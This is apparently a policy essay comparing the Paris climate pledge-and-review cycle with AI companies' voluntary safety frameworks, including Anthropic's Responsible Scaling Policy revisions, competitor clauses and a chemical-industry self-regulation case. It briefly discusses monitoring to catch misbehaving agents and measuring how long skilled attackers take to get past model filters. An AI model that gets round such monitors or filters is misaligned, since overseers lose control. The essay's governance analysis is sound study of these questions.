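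The Paris cycle is meant to tighten pledges over time, but its progression clause only weakly prevents backsliding, as Brazil showed in December 2020. Brazil repeated its earlier target of cutting emissions to 43 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, but it had since raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 billion tonnes to 2.8 billion. The same percentage therefore allowed 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. Brazil later strengthened the target, but nobody had the power to reject the weaker version.

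### Why repetition might deepen a pledge

The Paris Agreement relies on four pressures instead of penalties. Public reports expose governments that fall behind to criticism from their peers. They can also reassure governments that would act if others did. Early buyers of clean technology lower its price for later buyers. Climate policies also give some companies, workers and voters a reason to want more of them.

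The political scientist Thomas Hale combined several of these ideas in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020), arguing that climate action differs from the usual free-rider problem in three ways. First, it often brings private as well as shared benefits. Closing a coal plant, for example, slows warming for everyone and cleans the air for people nearby. Second, some countries want to act more than others, so they will move without waiting for the rest. Third, action has increasing returns, because early action makes later action cheaper or more attractive. Where all three conditions hold, the main obstacle is that many countries have too little reason to start, and a good institution helps willing countries begin and repeatedly invites the others to join.

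Hale's account is compatible with the treaty model of Downs and colleagues, who allowed that cheaper technology could reduce the temptation to cheat. The two accounts differ on how often that happens. If deeper emissions cuts stay expensive, Hale's flexible pledges do not reduce the temptation.

The economist Bård Harstad models a different mechanism in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2023). Each country proposes its own contribution, and the whole set takes effect only if every country accepts it. A rejection delays the deal until the next attempt.

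Suppose two countries bargain this way, and both know that a delay would reduce the deal's value to the second country by 5 percent. The first country can trim its pledge until the second loses just under 5 percent, because the second will still prefer signing to waiting. The second can do the same. But then the deal that either could get by waiting is also smaller, so both can trim again. Repeating this reasoning leaves each country pledging only what it would have done alone.

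Uncertainty can stop pledges from shrinking. If the first country doesn't know how patient the second is, every cut to its pledge raises the risk that the second will reject it, so it may pledge more to be safe. In theory, then, this kind of bargaining raises contributions only when the parties are uncertain how much delay would hurt each side.

Economists who tested a simplified version of the model in a laboratory got more encouraging results. The procedure improved outcomes in every setting they tried, and the improvement lasted best in the setting without uncertainty, where the theory predicted no gain. They suggest that some people will cooperate if others do, and that the procedure lets these people find out, without risk, whether their partners are like them.

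Paris gives countries less protection than that. No country's pledge depends on the others accepting theirs, so a government that pledges a lot can end up being the only one that does. The same is true of the Seoul frameworks.

### Review in a laboratory game

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether review changes what people do or only what they promise. They put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of five. Each student got five black poker chips worth 10 cents each, 15 red ones worth €1 each, and a separate fund of €19 (€15 in the first five groups) that was at risk. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Above 50, the chance of the loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100.

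The 25 black chips alone could not protect a group from disaster, so someone had to give up red ones. Once a group has contributed more than 50 chips, each additional red chip lowers the chance of disaster by two percentage points. This reduction is worth 40 cents to each player, who also receives the usual 5 cents for every chip contributed. The giver ends up 55 cents worse off, while the group gains €1.25. The black chips represent ordinary emission cuts, and the red ones represent expensive measures such as removing carbon dioxide from the air.

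The players first proposed group targets, and the median proposal became the target. They then made nonbinding individual pledges and contributed chips in two stages. Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another from 1 to 6, as in German schools, with no penalty beyond some embarrassment. They did this either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

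In all four versions, the groups pledged less than their target and contributed less than they had pledged. Reviews before the contributions or at the end led to significantly higher targets, and pledges rose at least slightly under all three kinds of review. Contributions hardly changed under the two earlier reviews. With a review at the end, they were 19 percent higher than without a review, which cut the average chance of disaster from 84 to 62 percent. However, the difference in contributions could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = 0.112).

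Review had no direct effect on contributions. It raised targets, higher targets raised pledges, and people who pledged more, or expected more from others, tended to give more. The effect could be lost at any of these steps. Players who pledged little almost always gave little, but those who pledged a lot gave anywhere from a lot to almost nothing.

The experiment tests one round of review well, but it can't show much about whether pledges rise over repeated rounds. The students played for money only once, after practice rounds in other groups, so nobody returned later with a record to improve. There were only nine or ten groups in each version, too few to rule out a moderate effect. But cooperation was easier in several respects than in climate policy, because the game had five players instead of nearly 200 and everyone could see exactly what everyone else had given.

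Free riders caused much of the shortfall in contributions. Only one player in the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had held back nearly everything in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged more than one and a half such players, and the other players in those groups gave less in response. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm and recommended combining it with other measures, such as agreements on particular gases.

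### What shaming can and cannot reach

Governments answer to voters, but the poker game did not include voters. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 American adults to imagine that the United States had joined Paris and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that the government had then passed no new laws, laws that cut emissions by 5 percent, or laws that cut them by 25 percent. Half of the respondents also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The table shows the percentage who approved of the government's actions.

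| What the government did | No foreign criticism | Foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 16 |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64 | 42 |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as pledged | 73 | 70 |

Without criticism, a government that made a fifth of its promised cut got most of the credit for making all of it. Keeping the full promise would have gained it only nine more points. If other countries criticised it only when it fell short, keeping the promise was worth about 30 points. That effect is large, but a government can reduce it by responding well. In a follow-up experiment, an apology and a promise to do better reduced the loss from 22 points to eight, while defiance did little to reduce it.

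Respondents were reacting to a made-up story they had just read, but real voters may never hear what foreign governments think of their climate policy. Even so, many people who work on climate policy expect shaming to have an effect. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* reports on a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists registered for the UN climate summits. Of these, 77 percent supported using the Paris reports to compare countries' efforts, and 57 percent expected this to have a substantial effect.

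The bottom row of the table matters most for whether pledges deepen. Those respondents read that the United States had done exactly what it pledged but that foreign countries had criticised it for doing too little. Approval barely changed, except among Democrats, where it fell nine points. So shame may help enforce a pledge but do little to raise one that was too small. A government that expects criticism can close the gap between its pledge and its actions by cutting emissions more or by pledging less. The students in Magdeburg gave each other a similar reason to pledge cautiously. When they graded each other at the end, a player who had pledged more got a worse grade than one who had pledged less and contributed the same amount.

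Joining the Paris Agreement may still shift opinion at home. In earlier survey experiments, *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019) reported much higher American support for emission controls in scenarios where the government had joined, even though its commitments were voluntary.

### Three rounds of pledges

Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 if countries keep their pledges, and how much it will warm if they only continue their current policies.

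| UNEP report | Warming if countries keep their pledges | Warming on current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, first round | 3–3.5°C | – |
| 2021, second round | 2.7°C | 2.8°C |
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025, third round under way | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The early improvement looks impressive, but the later rows show much less progress. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributed a third of that year's 0.3°C improvement to changes in method. Another 0.1°C would be lost once UNEP stopped counting the American pledge. So little remained that UNEP said the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". A year later, Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported projected warming of 2.6°C. That is 0.1°C above the top of the 2025 range, about the increase the American withdrawal would explain.

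A second group of analysts finds even less progress. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming at 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, unchanged from the year before, and at 2.7°C on current policies, slightly higher than in 2021. It concludes that collective action has essentially stalled for five years and that the third round of pledges ended without meaningfully improving the outlook. The projection that also counts long-term targets did improve, from 2.2 to 2.1°C, but these targets are easier to announce because most of the people who announce them will have left office by the time they fall due.

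Many countries also missed the February 2025 deadline for the third round of pledges. By the end of that September, only 60 parties, under a third of the total, had submitted or announced a pledge (UN News, 2025). By October 2026 about two thirds had done so, according to the UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Submitting a pledge is one of the few things the agreement legally requires, but countries faced no penalty for missing the deadline. Governments also rarely used the chance to raise their existing targets. Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on the 2025 report, notes that only 13 countries, with less than 1 percent of global emissions, had updated their targets for 2030.

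The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the US targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming. When stronger pledges depend on domestic politics, progress can reverse after a change of government. Climate Action Tracker's analysts say Canada and New Zealand have also been rolling back climate policies.

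Countries' pledges also fall far short of the goal they set. If all countries kept their new pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. Even a path that temporarily exceeds 1.5°C and returns to it by the end of the century would take a cut of 45 percent, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Another UN report the same month projected a cut of only 6 percent by 2035, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The two reports evidently calculate the reduction differently, but both find a very large gap.

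Delay means that emissions must later be cut faster. UNEP's earlier 1.5°C path, starting in 2019, required annual cuts averaging 5 percent. The new one requires 5.7 percent a year between 2025 and 2035, even though it allows a higher peak in temperature. A country that had repeated its old pledge unchanged would have fallen behind the required pace.

### The agreement or cheap solar power

The fall in projected warming since 2015 is the best evidence for the Paris model, but only if the agreement caused it. UNEP reports that over the same ten years, solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and governments adopted many more climate policies, some of which measurably reduced emissions. It also reports that emissions growth slowed from an average of 1.7 percent a year before 2016 to 0.8 percent since.

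Solar panels were getting cheaper well before Paris, largely because of German subsidies from 2000 onwards and then mass production in China. Germany and China would presumably have continued these efforts without a treaty, and buyers elsewhere would still have wanted cheap electricity. Paris may have added to demand by convincing investors that governments were serious, but as Barrett and Dannenberg pointed out at the time, nobody can observe what emissions would have been if the conference had failed.

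Climate Action Tracker's projected warming under current policies has been flat since 2021, even though clean technology kept spreading and clean electricity met all of the growth in global electricity demand in 2025. So cheaper technology did not by itself produce stricter pledges. Pledges stood still as the power sector improved, partly because total energy use was growing and governments were still approving new fossil fuel projects. Hale's increasing returns look real for solar panels, but they have influenced what governments are willing to promise too weakly to support the theory.

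Jen Iris Allan had warned of something like this in *Dangerous Incrementalism of the Paris Agreement* (2019). Allan argued that the agreement mostly repackaged rules from earlier climate talks that had already proved inadequate, and that by celebrating it as a solution, governments and campaigners gave those rules unearned legitimacy.

The first charge understates what was new about Paris. Unlike Kyoto, it brought nearly every country into one cycle of reporting and review, with at least an expectation that pledges would rise. A stricter agreement might also have had far fewer members. Harstad's work on the move from Kyoto to Paris treats this trade-off between strong pledges and wide participation as central.

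The survey experiments give mixed evidence on the second charge, that celebration breeds complacency. Tingley found that people demanded more once their country had joined. But respondents gave 64 percent approval to a fifth of the promised cut, much as Allan feared. After three rounds, a defender of Paris can fairly say that it has done no visible harm and keeps governments participating, which is a more modest defence than its supporters first made.

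### The same parts in AI

Most of the pieces of the Paris cycle have some counterpart in AI, but the pieces don't connect.

| Step | Status under Paris | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Own pledge | Duty to submit it, no duty to achieve it | Safety frameworks promised at Seoul |
| Common report | Duty | Hiroshima reporting framework, voluntary |
| Expert review | Duty to undergo it | No official review, only private ratings |
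| Collective stocktake | Duty | None |
| New pledge | Duty every five years, with "progression" expected | Companies revise at will, in either direction |

The Hiroshima reporting framework comes closest to the Paris transparency rules. It grew out of a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments agreed in 2023, under Japan's presidency. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a common questionnaire on how companies apply the code, including how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-made content. The first reports appeared that April. They came from twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese technology companies, but not Meta or xAI.

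The OECD publishes companies' answers, and its overview of the first set compared practices across the group. It doesn't verify or grade the answers, so a developer that says it tests its models "extensively" gets no feedback from anyone who has examined the tests. Under Paris, experts review each country's report and identify areas for improvement. Private ratings by the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI provide some outside assessment, but no company has agreed to respond to their findings.

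A stricter questionnaire would have limited effect while companies can still weaken their pledges, as they did in most of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced. Even a progression clause as soft as the one in the Paris Agreement would have forced them to argue that the new version was stronger overall. Anthropic and Meta added many commitments while loosening others, so they would probably have made that argument, and without a common measure it would have been hard to disprove.

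AI developers were more punctual than governments. More than half of the Seoul signatories had a framework within about two months of the deadline, a share that Paris members had not reached seven months after theirs. The comparison favors the companies, since writing a policy document for one firm takes much less work than writing a plan for a national economy.

### No tonnes to count

UNEP can calculate how far the Paris pledges fall short because emissions can be added together. Some pledges limit total emissions, some limit emissions per unit of output, and some promise a cut from a forecast, but analysts can convert them all to tonnes, sum them and compare the total with a temperature goal. AI safety measures have no common unit, so nobody can add ten weeks of weapons-related testing at one developer to a new filter at another and calculate how much of the danger remains.

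This weakens every mechanism that relies on comparison. It is harder to reassure a company that can't tell whether its rival's safeguards match its own. It is also harder to shame a company for falling short. Tingley and Tomz could describe a government that promised 25 and delivered 5, but a critic of an AI framework often has to argue about whether a threshold was "substantially" passed. Developers have made comparison harder still by deleting figures from their frameworks.

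Some parts of AI safety can be measured. A company could report what share of its training runs it monitors, how many minutes pass before someone sees an alert, or how many hours skilled attackers need to get past its filters. A progression rule could apply to each measure, so that the number of hours, for example, could rise from one round to the next but not fall. Companies would find ways to make these figures look better, as Brazil did with its baseline. A company could report more hours for the same filter by hiring less skilled attackers. Even so, the figures would be easier to dispute than adjectives such as "robust".

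### Whether safety gets cheaper with use

Hale's theory applies to AI only if safety measures get cheaper over time, as solar panels did. There are reasons to expect that they will. A test for weapons knowledge is expensive to design but cheap to run again, and other companies can copy a published method for almost nothing. Some safeguards also need far less computing than they once did. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its first "constitutional classifiers," which filter dangerous requests, added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run a model. A year later, it reported that a new version added about 1 percent.

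Safety work also brings private benefits of the kind Hale described. Customers want models that don't delete their files, and monitoring that detects a misbehaving agent may also detect theft.

But a solar panel that produces enough electricity for a house this year will still do so next year, while an AI safeguard may not stay adequate. Opponents learn to get around filters, and a test that was hard enough for one model may be of little use for assessing its successor. OpenAI had to add monitoring in 2026 because its old arrangements were no longer adequate for its models. Any given safeguard can therefore get cheaper while adequate safety gets more expensive. The main burden of some promises is lost time. Better engineering can make a test quicker, but it won't reduce what a company loses by pausing for three months while its rivals keep releasing models.

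The timetable would also need to change. On a five-year cycle, the companies that made commitments to the White House in July 2023 would not have to revise them until July 2028. Frontier models improve within months, so a useful AI cycle would have to run at least once a year, and reviewers would have to finish before the model under review became obsolete.

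## Promises that depend on what competitors do

Several AI developers' safety promises include competitor clauses, which let or require a company to change its safeguards according to what other developers do. Some of these clauses strengthen safeguards, and others release the company from its promises. The Paris Agreement, by contrast, does not require countries to match one another's pledges.

### Two stable outcomes

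Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard, such as two months of testing before every release. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A drops it | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A company would lower its payoff from 4 to 3 by dropping the safeguard while the other keeps it, and from 2 to 0 by restoring it alone after both have dropped it. Both keeping it and both dropping it are therefore stable outcomes, although both companies prefer the first.

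A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will keep the safeguard with probability *p*, keeping it is worth 4*p* to A and dropping it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). A does better by keeping it only if *p* is above two-thirds. That threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. Suppose A gets its 4 only if all five of its rivals keep the safeguard, and it gives each an independent 90 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so A drops the safeguard even though it expects each rival to keep it.

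The table also assumes that a company does better when both keep the safeguard than when it drops the safeguard alone. If dropping it alone were worth 5, because the company would win many customers, each company would drop it whatever the other did. A promise to keep the safeguard if the other company does would then be worthless without a penalty for breaking it.

Suppose company A tests for eight weeks and company B for four. If both have promised to match the more careful company, B has to go up to eight, and A can add a ninth week knowing that B will have to follow. If each may instead match the less careful company, A can cut its testing to four weeks, and cut again if B later drops to two. Letting A match B's cuts may discourage B from cutting at all, because B gains less from a cut if it expects A to do the same. But if B cuts anyway, the public gets less testing from both.

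### Anthropic's pause commitment

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their capability level. A footnote added that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's models to do so. The company told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the pause commitment was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

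Anthropic's 2023 policy had one narrow exception, which Williams and Freund quote. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

Anthropic widened the exception in version 2, in October 2024, so that it no longer required a bad actor or an emergency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) keeps this wording, again in a footnote. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a significant effort to persuade the US government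 to regulate. The main text still promised to pause training if a new model became as capable as one that Anthropic could not yet protect properly from theft.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It also turned some future safeguards, including security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves from stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals lagged behind, but now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

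Under the new policy, Anthropic must explain in its regular Risk Reports why it is going ahead with its models. If a major reason is that rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A separate roadmap lists safety goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as binding. The policy also has three new clauses about competitors.

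| Evidence about competitors | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models, or soon to have them, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay as needed to do so |
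| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

All three clauses push Anthropic towards stronger safety measures. But the two that could cause a delay depend on evidence about every relevant competitor, so if even one is careless or secretive, Anthropic may not have to match the others. A single careful competitor can trigger only the third clause, which requires effort but not a delay.

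Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still contained both delay clauses. By then Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and had rewritten the definition of "highly capable", which determines when the two clauses apply. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if the effective scale of training normally grew ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth. The company specified in July that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. A model could therefore do a great deal of the research that sustains progress without triggering either promise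 to delay.

Other changes in version 3.4 strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Anthropic must now disclose that it has redacted parts of a public Risk Report, but it has to show the full text to only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

### Clauses at other companies

OpenAI's competitor clause, introduced in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which applied even before a rival had released anything. But the minimum level of protection still depends on the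 least careful rival, and it is easy to exceed if that company has almost no safeguards.

Google DeepMind had made a broader reservation two months earlier. It presented the safeguards in its framework as recommendations for the industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not specify which developers or how many. Google DeepMind therefore made its safeguards conditional on the rest of the industry before Anthropic did, though Anthropic had promised more and so had more to withdraw.

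Meta's promise depended on what rivals' models could do. Its February 2025 framework reserved the highest risk rating for models that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophe scenarios. If a competitor had already released a model that made the same attack possible, Meta's model would arguably no longer be unique. Anthropic had ruled out this reasoning in 2023.

Companies have also retreated from other promises one after another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Competition may have contributed, but so may government demand, which would have affected all four companies at once.

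### The case for Anthropic's change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a much longer defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next danger thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required the company to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or causing a similar delay by slowing it down.

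This also affected how the company judged its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so staff were under enormous pressure to find that it had not. Karnofsky did not think they had made any unreasonable calls. But the calls had become close. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, while admitting that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would mainly have required a written case on the risks, since the required security was already in place. The pressure would presumably have been worse at higher thresholds.

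A company that paused alone might also fail to persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this uncertainty a grey zone and expects it to last a long time. A company that paused during this period would look alarmist and might help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He adds that the leading developer is the most credible one to propose a joint slowdown, so a developer that falls behind may have less influence over one.

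He thinks the payoff table with two stable outcomes does not describe the industry, or at least not all of it. He expects some companies close behind the leaders to treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, those companies would drop the safeguard whatever Anthropic did, so no promise by Anthropic could bring them to the better outcome.

### Whether an honest weak promise is better

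Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but came to give it qualified approval. As they saw it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures, which they preferred. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more unilaterally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. And if the problem really was collective action, they wrote, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

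Anthropic can still justify a release by pointing to its rivals, so the temptation to do so remains. But it now has to make that argument in a published report and get it past the board and the trust, which is an improvement on the earlier footnote.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that admitting the change early was better than breaking the promise later, but argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic should still face consequences. People had relied on the promise. When a critic complained that the pause conditions were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had replied that they were "very clear". Drake Thomas, another employee, later conceded that staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

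Mowshowitz makes two further points that are hard to answer. The first is that public anger at a broken promise was the policy's main enforcement mechanism, so the anger is not a reason to stop making promises. The second is that the old exception applied only if another developer had reached the threshold first or was about to, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to cross it. The collective action argument is weaker for a company in the lead, because its rivals are trying to catch it. The new clause for that situation only partly solves this, because it requires clear evidence that no other developer is close.

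Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index thought the retreat had weakened safety frameworks across the industry.

Mowshowitz also quotes harsher critics. Max Tegmark mocked Anthropic for asking people to trust its safety promises in 2024 and then dropping them in 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said AI companies abandon demanding safety promises when the time comes to keep them, and he could recall only one exception. Oliver Habryka, who had often discussed the policy with Anthropic staff, called the old version unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it. But he said people should still hold Anthropic accountable for breaking its promises. He also wanted it to stop scaling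 and campaign for a pause, though not because the old policy required it. These complaints are better evidence of lost trust than of support for the old pause commitment.

A strong promise may change what a company does even if the company would later break it, so an honest weak promise is not automatically better. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with protections against misuse that the company would not otherwise have achieved. He attributes them mostly to a public goal that the leadership supported, and less to the threat of having to stop. Because the old policy contained both, its record cannot show how well the goal would have worked alone.

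Events since then have also weakened the idea that no company could slow down by itself. OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 to strengthen monitoring, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, both without waiting for their rivals. These steps were limited, and Anthropic can still train models during its pause. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. By early December the pause had lasted less than a week, far too short to tell whether it would meet those conditions.

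A fourth option was a narrower promise that Anthropic would actually keep. Karnofsky has a private document on the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone. He has not turned it into a commitment because he doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances reliably in advance. That is a fair objection to a binding rule covering every case, but a weaker one to a modest commitment, such as a fixed 30-day delay with published reasons whenever a model crosses a threshold without the recommended safeguards. Such a delay would be a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, and outsiders could easily tell whether Anthropic had kept its word.

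### "We would pause if others did"

In 2026 several company leaders said they would accept a slowdown if it applied to everyone. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Bloomberg in Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. In the summer, Dario Amodei and Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

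If these leaders mean what they say, they are in the situation shown in the payoff table, where both companies want to keep the safeguard but each needs to trust that the other will keep it too. Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told City AM that the company was "locked in a race" because it believed no one else would act responsibly. If the other leading developers believe the same about Anthropic, they can all go without the safeguard even though each sincerely prefers that everyone keep it.

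Their statements don't yet define a pause, which could cover training, internal use, public release or all three. A developer that stopped only its releases could keep improving its models in private and end the pause further ahead.

Companies would also have to check on one another. Karnofsky writes that it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or even how capable their models are, especially models still in training or used only internally. He describes Anthropic's competitor clauses as signals of intent that do not solve the coordination problem, and considers both their benefits and drawbacks small. Inspectors with access to data centres and training records could raise each company's confidence above the two-thirds in the example. Broken promises lower that confidence, so Anthropic's earlier retreat makes its conditional offer harder to believe.

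The leaders have not said whose participation they would need for a pause. Hassabis was asked about a pause that included every company and every country, which any one unwilling developer could block. A pause among the three or four leading companies would be much easier to arrange, but it could last only as long as their lead over the rest.

Two companies can each truthfully say they would pause if the other did, yet both keep training for years because neither stops first. Treaties often deal with this problem by taking effect only once enough states have ratified them, so no state is bound alone. Developers could sign a similar agreement, with named participants, a start date, inspection rights and conditions for resuming work. They would probably need government support, since an agreement among competitors to hold back products could break competition law.

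## Audits and expulsion in the chemical industry's code

Competitors could trust one another's safety promises more easily if someone inspected each company and those caught cheating faced a penalty. The American chemical industry ran a voluntary code for about fifteen years without compulsory inspections, then required outside audits. The government collects data on each plant's pollution, so researchers could compare companies in the code with companies outside it.

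### A code that members graded themselves

Canada's chemical association conceived the code, Responsible Care, in 1984, the same year a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the code in 1988 or 1989 (accounts differ) and made it a condition of membership. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's disaster hurt them all. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the industry rose from 40 percent in 1980 to 58 percent in 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

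Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety, transport and relations with neighbours. The code did not specify results. For example, it required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could revoke a company's membership for persistent violations, but one board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it never expelled a member.

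At first, only a consultant who compiled the reports knew how each company was doing. The association then tightened its oversight in steps, and Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes most of them.

| Year | What the association added |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Optional visits by managers from other companies and a community representative |
| 1996 | A deadline of December 1999 for adopting every practice, and disclosure of lagging companies' names to a board committee |
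| 1998 | Public reports by each company on at least one goal it had set itself |
| 2000 | A ranking of all 191 members on parts of the code, for members only |
| 2002 | A vote to require outside audits and publish each company's results |
| 2005–2007 | The first compulsory audits, which all members had to complete by the end of 2007 |

### Whether members cleaned up faster

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic releases that plants must report to the government, and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. A plant's total for the year was

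*E* = Σ *e*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ,

where *e*ᵢ is the number of pounds of chemical *i* that it released and *q*ᵢ is the smallest accidental spill of that chemical that a company has to report. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

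Companies that polluted more than similar ones in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier branches. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to belong.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method estimates the effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the code did not speed up improvement, but weak evidence that the code slowed it.

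The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about two. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped mainly by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it. But members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made their emissions look higher than they were.

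Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the code's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that did not. A company that finds pollution hard to cut might join to get advice, and would have lagged behind even if it had not joined. So they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana also comes under the code, even though local conditions there have not changed.

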